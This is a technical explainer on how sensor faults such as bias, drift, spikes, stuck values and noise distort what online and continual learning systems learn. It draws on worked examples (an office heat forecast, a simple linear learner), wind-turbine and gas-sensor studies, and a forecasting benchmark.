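# How sensor malfunctions and corrupted inputs shape what a system learns during online and continual learning

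## Learning after deployment and the ways sensors fail

Online and continual learning are ways of training a model on data that arrive while it is in use. In many such systems, the data come from sensors such as thermometers, microphones, pressure gauges, or the air-flow meter in a car engine. A sensor fault is a failure in the measurement chain that makes a reading differ from the true value by more than the instrument's specified error. If the model trains on the faulty readings, they can change its parameters (the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) as well as its current output, and repairing the sensor does not undo the changes to the parameters.

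A thermostat holds an office at 20 °C. A separate model reads its own temperature sensor on the wall and forecasts how much heat the office will use in the next hour. One night, that sensor starts reading 5 °C too high. If the model is frozen, meaning that engineers trained it before installation and nothing in it changes afterwards, it now forecasts the heat use of a 25 °C room. Its forecasts stay too high until a technician replaces the sensor on Friday. From the next reading on, they are as good as they were before the fault.

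Suppose instead that the model keeps learning. A meter records the heat the office used, and after each hour the model adjusts its parameters to bring its forecast closer to the meter's reading. After enough hours, a sensor reading of 25 yields the right forecast for a room at 20 °C, and for the rest of the week the model forecasts better than the frozen one. On Friday the new sensor correctly reads 20, but the model still makes its 5-degree correction and forecasts the heat use of a room at 15 °C. Its forecasts stay wrong until it has readjusted to the meter's readings.

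Car mechanics deal with this problem during repairs. Operation CHARM's *Computers and Control Systems*, a reposted service manual, instructs them to clear an engine computer's adaptive memory after replacing a component, to erase what the computer stored from the original part. Isuzu's *Mass Air Flow (MAF) Sensor Relearn* (2017) gives a longer procedure for certain diesel trucks. If no fault codes are present, the technician clears the learned air-flow value, checks that its status reads "Not Learned", and accelerates from a standstill at full throttle until the engine computer has learned a new value. Isuzu requires the same procedure after a change of air cleaner or turbocharger, because the learned value compensates for variations in the intake duct as well as in the sensors, and the two contributions can't be separated using that value alone.

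Learning can still help while a sensor fault lasts, as it does in the office, so none of this makes the frozen model the better design. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a controller that updates its parameters at every step in use. In one experiment, the researchers added random noise to two of its inputs, gradually raising the standard deviation to 0.1, and compared the controller with an identical copy whose learning rate was set to zero. The learning version travelled significantly further, though this result only covers performance during the fault.

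### From the room to the parameters and back

A reading passes through several stages before it alters a model. In a common type of thermometer, the air temperature changes the electrical resistance of a sensing element, electronics turn the resistance into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. Software may then average several readings, fill a gap, or rescale the series so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

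*What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 70 works on learning in microcontroller-class devices, breaks down the steps that follow. A first block compresses the prepared data. An admission condition decides whether the result enters a small buffer, and a trigger decides when training on the buffer starts. The prediction algorithm produces the output, and a learning mechanism uses the buffered data to rewrite the prediction algorithm. When researchers evaluate such a system on a changing stream, they commonly use each sample first for a prediction and then for an update, so a faulty reading can distort both. A faulty reading that stays in the buffer can also distort an update after the sensor has been repaired.

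The admission condition is the natural place for gating, which means deciding before an update whether to train on a reading. Without this check, every later stage processes the false reading of 25 from the office wall in the same way as a true one.

Each update to a learning system changes the model that processes the next reading. In some systems, the model's output also changes what the sensor measures next. If the office forecast controlled the boiler, for example, a forecast that was too low would cool the room, and the sensor would then measure a temperature partly caused by the model's error. A smart speaker that learns its owner's voice has feedback only through its parameters, while a robot arm has feedback through both its parameters and its surroundings.

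### Kinds of learning and kinds of drift

Online learning means updating a model as each observation or small batch arrives. Fuel control in cars is an everyday example. While the engine runs, its computer makes short-term corrections to the amount of fuel, which it discards when the engine stops. According to a manual reposted by Operation CHARM, the computer learns long-term corrections from them and stores these in a table indexed by engine speed and load.

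Continual learning means learning from a changing sequence of data or tasks while trying to keep earlier knowledge. Pavan and colleagues give the example of a brain-machine interface that reads electrical activity from the scalp and learns to recognise new motor commands one after another. Training on new commands tends to overwrite the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes two such methods. Tent changes a network's normalisation parameters, which rescale its internal signals, to make its predictions more confident. MOS is designed for detectors that find objects in laser range scans (LiDAR). It keeps earlier versions of the detector and combines them while the device runs, as the corruption of the scans changes. The paper instead proposes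 leaving the detector frozen and training small repair modules in advance, for sensors that still deliver data but in damaged form.

Concept drift is a real change in the relation between the inputs and the quantity to be predicted. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large pretrained models in robots and other mobile devices, gives the example of mechanical wear in a robot. Wear changes the friction in the joints, so the same motor command produces a different movement, and a model that predicts movement from commands should change accordingly.

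Sensor drift is a fault in which the error grows gradually, even though the world may not be changing. The official vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) makes this distinction too. Its term *instrumental drift* covers changes in indication that come from the instrument and excludes changes in the quantity being measured.

Machine learning uses the term "drift" more loosely. Pavan and colleagues classify a pressure sensor with drifting measurements under their "concept drift regime". This fits their definition, which requires only that the joint distribution of sensor data and labels change over time. That distribution can change because the sensor has changed or because what it measures has changed, and telling the two apart requires information from outside that data stream.

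### What a faulty reading looks like

Most sensor faults fit into a single equation:

z = g·x + b + ε

Here x is the true quantity, z the reading, g the gain, b the offset and ε the instrument's ordinary random noise. A working, calibrated sensor has g = 1 and b = 0. Each fault either changes one term of the equation or makes z stop depending on x.

| Fault | Reading | A plausible cause |
|---|---|---|
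| Bias | z = x + b + ε, with b constant and not 0 | A hard impact shifts a robot's joint sensor |
| Gain error | z = g·x + ε, with g constant and not 1 | Wrong calibration factor |
| Drift | z = g(t)·x + b(t) + ε, with g or b moving slowly over time | Ageing, vibration or wear |
| Stuck-at | z = s, a fixed value, whatever x does | Fault in the analogue-to-digital converter |
| Spike | z = x + δ + ε for a moment, with δ large | Short circuit in a connection |
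| Excess noise | z = x + ε + η, with η much more variable than ε | Low battery voltage |
| Dropout | No z arrives | Flat battery, or a sensor offline for maintenance |

Bias and gain error are easy to confuse when the measured quantity hardly varies. In a room at 20 °C, a sensor with a gain of 1.1 reads 22 °C, and so does a sensor with a bias of 2 °C. The difference shows in a cold store at 0 °C, where the first sensor reads 0 °C and the second reads 2 °C.

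Drift is bias or gain error that changes over time, and how large it appears depends on how long the sensor is observed. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites a data sheet that bounds the gain drift of electrochemical sensors at 5% a year. Spread evenly, that is less than a thousandth of a percent per hour. If a model updates every minute, drift would make no visible difference between consecutive readings, yet after a year a reading could be 5% off.

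Authors also use the fault names differently. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) defines drift as a constant offset across all the data the model receives, which the table above lists as bias. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates faults in vibration sensors, treats the two as separate faults but notes that a bias can result from drift during earlier recordings. Comparing results on "drift" across benchmarks therefore requires checking the formula each one uses.

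Real faults don't fit the formulas neatly. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan examined data from wireless sensor networks of the 2000s and traced some of the causes. A converter fault made a chlorophyll sensor in a lake report four to five times the actual concentration. An accelerometer became noisy when its supply voltage fell below 5 volts. In a Berkeley laboratory, low batteries caused a combination of excess noise and stuck values in temperature sensors, so one cause produced two of the fault types in the table.

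### Silence and plausible numbers

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on smart homes, distinguishes fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, from non-fail-stop faults, which leave it running but producing incorrect data. This distinction matters more to a learner than the shape of the error. A fail-stop fault is easy to notice, and because no readings arrive, the learner loses information but does not learn anything false.

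That holds only as long as the software records a missing reading as missing. Many programs need a number in every slot, so they fill the gap with one. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* simulated total sensor failure by setting one input to 0, which is realistic, but 0 can also be a valid reading. On data rescaled to a mean of 0, it is the average reading. The same problem appears in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark with ten failure modes. Its formula for a stuck sensor holds the sensor at 0 at the lowest severity, which is the channel's average on the benchmark's rescaled data, so a range check would always pass it.

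Some faults are easy to detect even though the sensor keeps reporting data. One humidity sample in the data of Sharma and colleagues was roughly three times its neighbours, and a simple limit on the rate of change would catch that. Calibration errors are harder to detect. A thermometer with a constant offset still shows warm afternoons and cool nights, and Sharma and colleagues called detecting such errors an open problem when there is neither a true value nor a model of expected behaviour to compare with. Coverage remains uneven in more recent work. In a table comparing their own detector with fifteen earlier methods, Borhani and colleagues list only three of the earlier methods as covering drift.

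Sharma and colleagues found faults in fewer than 0.01% of the samples in one six-month dataset and in close to 20% of the samples in another that ran for three months. Most of that difference comes from how long a fault lasts before somebody notices it, since individual faults were infrequent in their data. Their counts cover only spikes, noise and stuck values. They exclude offsets, gain errors and slow drift, which are the faults most likely to be mistaken for good data.

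### Which systems learn after release

Most models deployed on small devices are frozen. Pavan and colleagues describe the usual practice as training a model on external hardware, then installing it on a device that only predicts. Work on devices that do learn has grown quickly, with most of the papers appearing after 2023, but much of that learning is brief. Of the 27 works that their survey lists under real applications, 21 adapt to a single change at installation. For example, a speaker enrols a new wake word, or a fan monitor with a motion sensor learns how its fan normally vibrates. The device then stops learning. A sensor fault can corrupt such a model only during this short learning period, but the effect can last for the life of the device.

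Four of the remaining works describe systems that accumulate new knowledge over time, for brain-machine interfaces and for recognising human activities. The last two describe systems that calibrate sensors by adapting to continuous change. One learns to correct a motion sensor for heat, on a processor with 8 kilobytes of memory inside the sensor's package. The other corrects a pressure sensor using occasional reference measurements. In this literature, then, sensor drift is the only practical reason for a small device to keep learning indefinitely. For the pressure sensor, that learning is only as safe as the reference measurements are reliable.

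Large models in robots are also mostly frozen, but for a different reason. According to Grover and colleagues, training on board usually needs more computing power, time and energy than a mobile robot can spare, while training in the cloud adds delay and needs a connection. They consider current test-time adaptation methods promising but often too slow or too computationally demanding for real-time use. As temperature alters sensor noise and vibration and wear shift the calibration, the fixed model's errors accumulate. These robots are like the frozen system in the office example, except that a technician may not come to fix the problem.

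The learning systems that people own tend to be small, with a few tables or calibration values instead of a neural network's millions of parameters. For example, a Ford (2025) service bulletin asks dealers to warn customers that the car's computer learns the parameters of its transmission, and that gear changes may feel firmer than normal for several days after a reset while it relearns them.

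## How faulty readings get into training data

Each training example for the office model pairs an input, the temperature from the wall sensor, with a target, the heat that the meter recorded over the next hour. Software matches the two by their timestamps and rescales the temperature before training. A fault can therefore enter through the input, the target, the rescaling or the timestamps. In reinforcement learning, a fault can also enter through the reward. A learner that stores past examples can train on the same faulty one many times.

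### Inputs and targets

When only the input is wrong, the model learns the sensor's error as if it were a property of the building. The 5-degree correction was one example. If the sensor instead sticks at 25 in February, the model learns to associate a reading of 25 with winter heat use. It may then forecast winter heat use on a warm day in May, when a repaired sensor correctly reads 25.

If the wall sensor works but the heat meter reads 10% low, each update lowers the forecasts a little until the model forecasts 10% less heat than the office uses. This is worse than the wall sensor's offset because learning makes the forecasts less accurate even while the fault lasts. If the engineers also check the forecasts against that meter, the model will look accurate.

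Training targets often come from a reference instrument that people trust more than the sensors under test. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) uses a dataset with targets of this kind, from an Italian city, to train a model that estimates carbon monoxide from five cheap gas-sensor channels and the weather. If the reference instrument were faulty, the model would learn a wrong calibration for all five channels.

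In other systems, a rule supplies the target. Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen (2026), in *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction*, trained a model on the temperatures of healthy turbines so that later departures from them would reveal damage. Turbine data don't come labelled as healthy or unhealthy, so the researchers treated any outage of more than 7 days as a major failure. They labelled the 90 days before it and the 5 days after it unhealthy, and everything else healthy. In one wind farm, many generators suffered from bearing slip, which causes sudden temperature spikes. The rule missed some of these spikes, so they stayed in the data labelled healthy.

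The same sensor can also supply both input and target. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* introduced SensorFault-Bench, a benchmark that includes two tasks in which a model uses the previous 96 hours of every channel to forecast the next 96. If a model trained on every such window, shifted one hour at a time, a single faulty reading would appear in the inputs of 96 training examples and in the targets of 96 others.

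### Rescaling and clocks

Suppose a month of good office readings runs from 15 to 25 °C. A common way to rescale them is

u = (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is the reading and min and max are the lowest and highest readings on record. Then the sensor produces one spike of 215 °C, and the software updates the maximum. The range grows from 10 degrees to 200.

| Room temperature | u before the spike | u after the spike |
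|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 21 °C | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 25 °C | 1 | 0.05 |

Before the spike, an input of 0.05 meant 15.5 °C. Now it means 25 °C, so the existing model treats a hot room as a cold one. A single faulty reading has caused every later good reading to reach the model wrongly scaled. If the model keeps learning, it slowly adjusts to the compressed scale, and it will be wrong again when somebody deletes the spike and restores the old range.

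A new model trained on the compressed data needs a temperature weight 20 times larger for a one-degree change to have the same effect on the forecast. In ordinary gradient training, each step is proportional to the input, so the steps towards that weight are 20 times smaller for the same error.

Rounding can make the loss permanent. In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) rescale each gas-sensor channel by its minimum and maximum, then round it to one of a fixed number of levels. With 16 levels and the range from the office example, all good readings would fall on two levels, with the boundary at about 21.7 °C. Readings of 16 °C and 21 °C would round to the same level, so training could not recover the difference between them.

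Faulty readings can also distort rescaling by mean and standard deviation. The Italian air data mark missing values with −200, and Landers deleted the rows that contained this marker. In an office with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, leaving the marker in one of every hundred readings would lower the mean to 17.8 °C and raise the standard deviation to 22 °C. A one-degree change would then be less than a twentieth of a standard deviation instead of half.

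Some forecasting models avoid long-term statistics by rescaling each input window with its own mean and spread, then reversing the operation on the forecast. SensorFault-Bench tested one such method, RevIN, which reduced the average error on good data in two of the four tasks but increased the average error under the most damaging fault in all four. A fault inside the window changes the statistics used to rescale that window, which may partly explain the increase.

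Timestamps can cause trouble even when every reading is correct. The office model should match the temperature at 9:00 with the heat used between 9:00 and 10:00. If the meter's clock is an hour slow, the software matches it with the heat used between 10:00 and 11:00, and the model learns that the building responds an hour later than it does. If the clock is an hour fast, the software matches the 9:00 temperature with the heat used between 8:00 and 9:00. Heavy heating in that hour helped to warm the room, so the model can learn that warm rooms need more heat. Checks on individual values can't find either error. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* cites reports of delayed entries, synchronisation delays and clock errors in the event logs of industrial plants.

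### Preprocessing that hides a fault

If a temperature sensor loses its connection from 18:00 to 8:00 and software fills the 14-hour gap with the last value, 21 °C, the record is the same as that of a sensor stuck at 21 °C. SensorFault-Bench simulates both missing data and stuck sensors by carrying the last value forward. Its missing-data fault affects all channels at the same time, while its stuck-sensor fault affects some of them, each over its own period.

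The benchmark's source data also had gaps, which its makers filled in the same way. The longest gap was 24 hours in a record of fine-particle pollution in Beijing and 13 hours 20 minutes in a record of wind-turbine power. Filled values make up 1.34% of the values that models must forecast in the Beijing test and 0.22% in the turbine test. These shares are small, but a model that trains on the filled stretches learns from examples in which the readings stay constant for up to a day.

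Chesterman and colleagues instead deleted every row with a missing value. They assumed that gaps occur independently of what the turbine is doing. If a sensor failed mostly in hard frost, deleting those rows would leave the model with few examples of frost. For faults during use, their software keeps the rest of the row. It replaces the unreliable reading with 0 and passes the network a second set of numbers that marks which readings are real, so the network can distinguish a missing value from a true 0.

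Clipping replaces any reading outside set limits with the nearest limit. With limits of 5 and 35 °C, the spike of 215 becomes 35, a believable temperature on a summer afternoon, so clipping destroys the evidence of a fault. It does protect the rescaling, since the range in the office example would grow to 20 degrees instead of 200, but marking the reading as missing would protect the range just as well.

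Averaging has a similar effect. Both the turbine study and SensorFault-Bench's turbine task combine six ten-minute values into an hourly mean. If five office readings are 20 °C and the sixth is a false 50 °C, the mean is 25 °C. A range check would catch the 50 °C reading but not the 25 °C mean, so the check has to come before the averaging.

A filter can even favour a faulty sensor over a working one. To remove weak signals, Dong and colleagues keep only the strongest channels in each measurement and set the others to 0. This handles a dead sensor well, but a sensor stuck at a high value would pass the filter every time and could cause a working sensor's reading to be set to 0.

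### Sensor errors in wind turbines

The turbine study, published in *Wind Energy Science*, is useful because it examines real sensor errors. The data come from 136 turbines in four offshore wind farms and cover about 1,000 turbine-years. Chesterman and colleagues describe the sensor failures as numerous but give no rate. They selected 12 cases with enough good data around them for a comparison, so the sample overrepresents long faults and can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

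The faults affected temperature sensors in gearboxes, generators, hydraulics and the turbine housing. Some combined an offset with a gain error and produced physically impossible values. Others made the readings drift slowly, and those readings might never have left the plausible range. A drifting sensor is also hard to tell from a worn bearing, since either can cause a slow rise in the recorded temperature.

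Some errors lasted several years. Operators often didn't notice them immediately, and once they did, they usually waited for scheduled maintenance to replace the sensor. At one farm, all gearbox signals were missing for more than two years, probably because of a communication failure. The researchers trained each farm's model on data from a single year, so a fault of that length could cover the entire training period. They removed what measurement errors they could from the training data, using thresholds set by experts. Thresholds catch impossible values but would miss a slow drift within the normal range.

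One study left sensor faults in the test data to see how a single bad sensor affects a trained model's predictions. In one turbine, a gearbox oil sensor suddenly started reading too high. Because the model had learned that gearbox temperatures rise together, it also predicted higher temperatures for a nearby bearing. The bearing's residual, the measured value minus the predicted one, became negative although the bearing was unchanged. That error could have hidden a real rise in bearing temperature. In another turbine, a sensor read too low and the residuals of healthy parts rose, which can cause false alarms.

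The remedy was to train the network with half its inputs hidden at random and to hide the faulty sensor during use. With the oil sensor hidden, the bearing's residual returned to its usual level. Across the 12 cases, statistical tests mostly showed no difference between residuals while a faulty sensor was hidden and residuals at other times. The model also warned of 20 of 22 gearbox and generator failures, though 5 of those warnings were marginal.

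Hiding the faulty readings from the model depended on a log of which sensors had failed and when. The researchers compiled the log with their industrial partners after running the model once on all the data and looking for unusual residuals. A model that updated every hour would have trained on years of faulty data before the log existed.

### Three years of gas sensors

The standard dataset on sensor drift comes from *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, 2012). It contains measurements from an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors whose combined response identifies a smell. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how a computer-controlled system exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases at different concentrations over 36 months. The system took 13,910 measurements,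 each summarised by 128 numbers, and the researchers divided them into ten batches by date. The researchers chose the gas each time, so the labels remain reliable while the sensor readings drift.

Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, measured how much the drift reduces accuracy. They first tested models by mixing all ten batches, so that training and test data came from the same months. They then trained on batches 1 to 5, which end in month 16, and tested on batches 6 to 10. They reported F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections into a number between 0 and 1.

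| Model | F1, all periods mixed | F1, trained on early batches and tested on later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble from the 2012 paper | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Schaller and colleagues' automatically assembled ensemble | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Drift may not explain the whole fall. Toluene makes up only 79 of the 3,633 measurements in batches 1 to 5, but 1,754 of the 10,277 in the later ones, according to Fonollosa and colleagues' batch counts. A model could also fail on toluene because it had seen so few examples of it.

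Landers excluded toluene and still found a large loss of accuracy. An ordinary neural network, trained on the first two batches and then frozen, averaged 57.6% accuracy across the other five gases in batches 6 to 10. One version, chosen partly because it scored at least 90% on batches 3 to 5, fell to 60.0% on batches 6 to 10. Good results in months 11 to 16 were therefore of little use in predicting the drop in accuracy from month 17 onwards.

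Landers also used the early drift to improve accuracy on later batches. After removing the effect of gas concentration, he estimated four directions in which the readings had moved during the first five batches, then trained the network to respond less to movement in those directions. Accuracy rose to 68.0%. Using four random directions instead gave 57.4%, no better than ordinary training.

Other methods update the classifier as the sensors age, which requires targets for the new readings. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) uses a few labelled measurements from each later batch. Its first version chooses the classifier's weights β to minimise

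½‖β‖² + ½C_S‖t_S − H_S β‖² + ½C_T‖t_T − H_T β‖²

The first term keeps the weights small. The second measures the error on the many early readings (S), and the third measures the error on the few late ones (T). In both error terms, t stands for the correct labels and H for the network's internal response to the readings. A high C_T lets the few late labels correct for the drift, but it gives any wrong label among them the same influence.

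The paper's second version also uses late measurements without labels. It runs a classifier trained on early data on these measurements, then trains the new classifier towards its predictions. Predictions used as training targets in this way are called pseudo-labels. The drifted readings therefore enter training twice, as inputs and through the targets that the outdated classifier derived from them.

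Dong and colleagues go further with a method that updates after every measurement and stores none. Output units compete to respond to each reading, and the winner supplies the label for the update. Of the 22 earlier methods in their comparison, they mark only three as supervising themselves in this way. They report higher accuracy than baseline methods in simulations with gradual drift, sensor failures and abrupt changes. The method is attractive for a device that nobody will visit with labelled gas samples, but once drift makes one gas look like another, the updates risk strengthening the mistake.

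The order in which experimenters collect the data also matters. In the three-year dataset, the gases came in random order. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations for Gas Classification Benchmarks* examines a 2013 wind-tunnel dataset in which each gas had its own block of time. The sensors drifted between blocks, so their readings before any gas arrived were largely enough to identify the gas that followed. A classifier could therefore score well on that data by learning the drift instead of how the sensors respond to each gas.

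### SensorFault-Bench

Unlike these field studies, SensorFault-Bench adds simulated faults to recorded data. Its four tasks are to forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing, the power of a wind turbine, the state of an electricity transformer and the occupancy of Californian freeways. Each model receives 96 hours of history. It forecasts one quantity 6 hours ahead in the first two tasks and all channels 96 hours ahead in the other two, with 7 channels for the transformer and 862 for the freeways.

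The benchmark damages the history in eight ways, one at a time. Sizes are in standard deviations (SD) of the training data.

| Scenario | Effect at the highest severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | Constant offset of 0.75 SD |
| Attenuation | Values multiplied by 0.25 |
| Noise | Random noise of 1 SD |
| Spike | One reading per channel raised by 7.5 SD |
| TimeStretch | Half the window resampled by a factor of 5 |
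| TimeCompress | Half the window resampled by a factor of 0.1, then the last value held |
| StuckSensor | Last value held for up to the whole window |
| MissingData | Last value held on all channels for about half the window |

Severity varies evenly from zero to these limits, and every scenario except MissingData affects at most half of the eligible channels. The limits are standard test settings, so they aren't estimates of how large or common faults are in the field.

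The main score is a model's mean squared error with the fault divided by its error without it, taken from the worst of the eight scenarios. On the electrical transformer task, a recurrent network (GRU) had a ratio of 1.06, while PatchTST, a transformer-based model, had 1.31. PatchTST still forecast more accurately during faults, with an error of 0.57 against the GRU's 0.71, because its error without faults was much lower. When the researchers narrowed the task to forecasting the transformer's oil temperature 6 hours ahead, the ratios of all seven models rose to between 5.6 and 7.5. Errors on undamaged data were tiny in that task, so even a small increase in error produces a large ratio.

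The benchmark leaves the targets as recorded in every scenario. If a sensor sticks, it still scores the forecast against what the working sensor measured. This isolates the fault's effect on the forecast, but a deployed learner has no second record from a working sensor. Its stuck sensor would also supply the next target, and the benchmark excludes both faults in targets and effects that feed back through the system.

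SensorFault-Bench measures the errors a model makes in use, not what it learns from faults. The closest it comes is a method that adds seven other kinds of simulated fault during training to make the model more robust. The method consistently reduced the damage on the freeway task, but on the Beijing and wind-turbine tasks it helped in some training runs and hurt in others.

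## How wrong readings become wrong parameters

A straight line is one of the simplest models that can learn from a sensor. It predicts y = wz + c, where z is the sensor reading, w the slope and c the intercept. It has only two parameters, so a little algebra is enough to work out how each kind of fault affects it.

After each example, the learner uses the residual e to update both parameters:

w ← w + α·e·z

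c ← c + α·e

The step size α sets how far the parameters move. If α is small enough, each update reduces the squared residual for that example.

Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, where x is the true value of the input, and a fault lasts long enough for the parameters to settle. If the input sensor reads 1 too high, its reading is z = x + 1, so the data follow y = 2(z − 1) = 2z − 2, and the learner learns that line. Similar substitutions give the other rows.

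| Fault | Line the learner settles on | Prediction at x = 3 after repair (correct value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Input reads 1 too high | y = 2z − 2 | 4 |
| Input reads 25% too high | y = 1.6z | 4.8 |
| Target reads 1 too high | y = 2z + 1 | 7 |
| Target reads 10% too low | y = 1.8z | 5.4 |

As in the office, the two input faults cause wrong predictions only after the repair, while the two target faults cause wrong predictions before and after it.

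A single spike can do harm in one update. Suppose x is 0, the sensor reads 10 and the step size is 0.01. The learner predicts 20, the target is 0, and the residual is −20. The slope changes by 0.01 × (−20) × 10 = −2, from 2 to 0. If the sensor had read x correctly and the target had spiked to 10 instead, the slope would have stayed the same and the intercept would have risen by 0.1. The input spike does more damage because it enters the slope update twice, once through the residual and once as the input that multiplies it, so its effect on the slope grows with the square of its size. A robust loss would reduce the damage by giving large residuals less influence.

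### How long an offset lasts

Now suppose that the line predicts a temperature, and the thermometer that supplies the targets starts reading 5 °C too high. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the slope stay fixed and only c learn, with a step size of 0.01. Each faulty sample moves c by 1% of the remaining distance to its new value, so after n samples c is wrong by

5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

After 100 faulty samples, the error in c is 3.17 °C. Once the thermometer works again, each clean sample removes 1% of the remaining error. After 100 clean samples the error is still 1.16 °C, and it takes 344 clean samples to bring it below 0.1 °C. If the samples arrive hourly, a four-day fault leaves an error above 0.1 °C for about two weeks.

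Control engineers often use recursive least squares (RLS) instead of plain gradient steps. After each sample, RLS finds the parameters that minimise a weighted sum of all squared residuals so far (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020, *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*). A residual from j samples ago has weight λʲ, where λ is the forgetting factor. With λ below 1, the weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), a measure of the learner's memory. For λ = 0.99, this is 100 samples.

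Goel and colleagues also work through RLS with a single parameter and a constant input. If that input is 1, as it is for an intercept, each update eventually corrects a fraction 1 − λ of the residual. A forgetting factor of λ = 0.99 therefore produces the same 3.17 and 1.16 as the step size of 0.01, if RLS has settled before the fault.

According to the same tutorial, engineers usually choose λ by trial and error, between 0.99 and 0.9999. The upper value gives a memory of 10,000 samples, or about 14 months of hourly readings. At that value, 100 faulty samples would shift c by only 0.05 °C, but halving that error would take about 6,900 clean samples. With λ = 1, the learner never discounts old data, and the error shrinks only as new samples dilute it.

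Žliobaitė and Hollmén, in *Fault Tolerant Regression for Sensor Data* (2013), argue against adapting a model to temporary sensor failures. The earlier model is still correct in principle, and there is little time to learn a stable new one before the sensor recovers or another sensor fails.

In the intercept example, suppose the input sensor reads 5 °C too high for 100 samples, the slope is 1 and, as before, the learner updates only c. A frozen model's absolute errors add up to 500, all during the fault. The learner's add up to 634, including those after the repair. Learning gives a lower total error than freezing the model only if the fault lasts at least 160 samples.

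The ranking reverses under squared error, which is 1,593 for the learner and 2,500 for the frozen model, because squaring gives more weight to the frozen model's large errors. Žliobaitė and Hollmén's advice therefore suits short faults and applications where many small errors do as much harm as a few large ones. It also suits any fault in the targets.

### Noise in the input

Random noise seems harmless because it averages out. In the targets, it does. In the inputs, it makes the learned slope too shallow.

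Let the reading be z = x + n, where the noise n has a mean of 0 and is independent of x. The slope that minimises the average squared residual is the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of z. With y = 2x, the noise adds nothing to the covariance, which is 2·var(x), but it does add to the variance:

w = 2 · var(x) / (var(x) + var(n))

Statisticians call the fraction var(x)/(var(x) + var(n)) the attenuation factor. If var(x) is 1 and var(n) is 0.25, the factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the learner settles around a slope of 1.6 instead of 2. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data only give a more precise estimate of 1.6.

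Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, describes the consequence for astronomy, where models predict the properties of stars from noisy spectra. The models underestimate high values and overestimate low ones. This attenuation would occur even with perfect labels and balanced data, though researchers may blame it on noisy labels or a shortage of extreme examples.

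While the noise lasts, a slope of 1.6 predicts better than the true slope of 2, with a mean squared error of 0.8 against 1.0. It becomes an error when a technician replaces the noisy sensor, because the learner then predicts 4.8 instead of 6 at x = 3. A low battery that makes a sensor noisy can therefore cause the same kind of damage as a calibration error, even though the readings were correct on average.

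Extra sensors help only if their information overlaps. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) shows that adding independent inputs leaves the attenuation unchanged, while adding correlated ones can reduce it. If four sensors measure the same x with independent noise of variance 0.25, the attenuation factor rises to 4/4.25 and the combined slope to 1.88.

Statisticians call regression with noisy inputs the errors-in-variables problem, and they have corrections for it. One correction treats each true input as an unknown and estimates it together with the slope. Ting extends this idea to neural networks, but the method needs the noise levels of both the inputs and the targets. If a fault suddenly made a sensor noisier, those figures would be out of date.

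*Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (Lai and Bernstein, 2023) derives a limit on how far the parameters estimated by recursive least squares (RLS) can end up from their true values. The limit holds when, among other conditions, the noise is bounded and the readings keep varying. A stuck sensor violates the second of these conditions.

### A stuck input

The true rule is still y = 2x, and the learner starts with the correct parameters, w = 2 and c = 0. The sensor sticks at 1 while x is 3. The target is 6, but the learner predicts 2, so the residual is 4.

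Because the reading is 1, every update changes w and c by the same amount. The residual disappears when w + c = 6, and the two parameters share the increase of 4 equally, ending at w = 4 and c = 2. With a step size of 0.01, the learner covers 87% of that distance in 100 samples. A fully converged learner predicts perfectly until the sensor is repaired. When the sensor then correctly reads 3, the learner predicts 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 instead of 6.

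The stuck readings don't determine how to divide the increase between slope and intercept, because any pair with w + c = 6 fits them equally well, including w = 6 with c = 0 and w = 0 with c = 6. The learner reaches w = 4 and c = 2 only because of where it started and how gradient steps work.

The repair does not necessarily restore the correct parameters. If x stays at 3, the learner moves to w = 1.6 and c = 1.2. It then predicts 6 correctly, but it would predict 1.2 at x = 0 and 9.2 at x = 5, where the correct values are 0 and 10. The remaining error can show up only when x changes.

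Persistent excitation, a condition from control theory, rules this out. It requires every window of a certain length to contain enough variation in the input to determine all the parameters. Formally, if φ = (z, 1), the sum of φφᵀ over each window must stay above some fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix. A stuck sensor fails this condition because the determinant of the sum over N readings is N² times their variance, which is 0.

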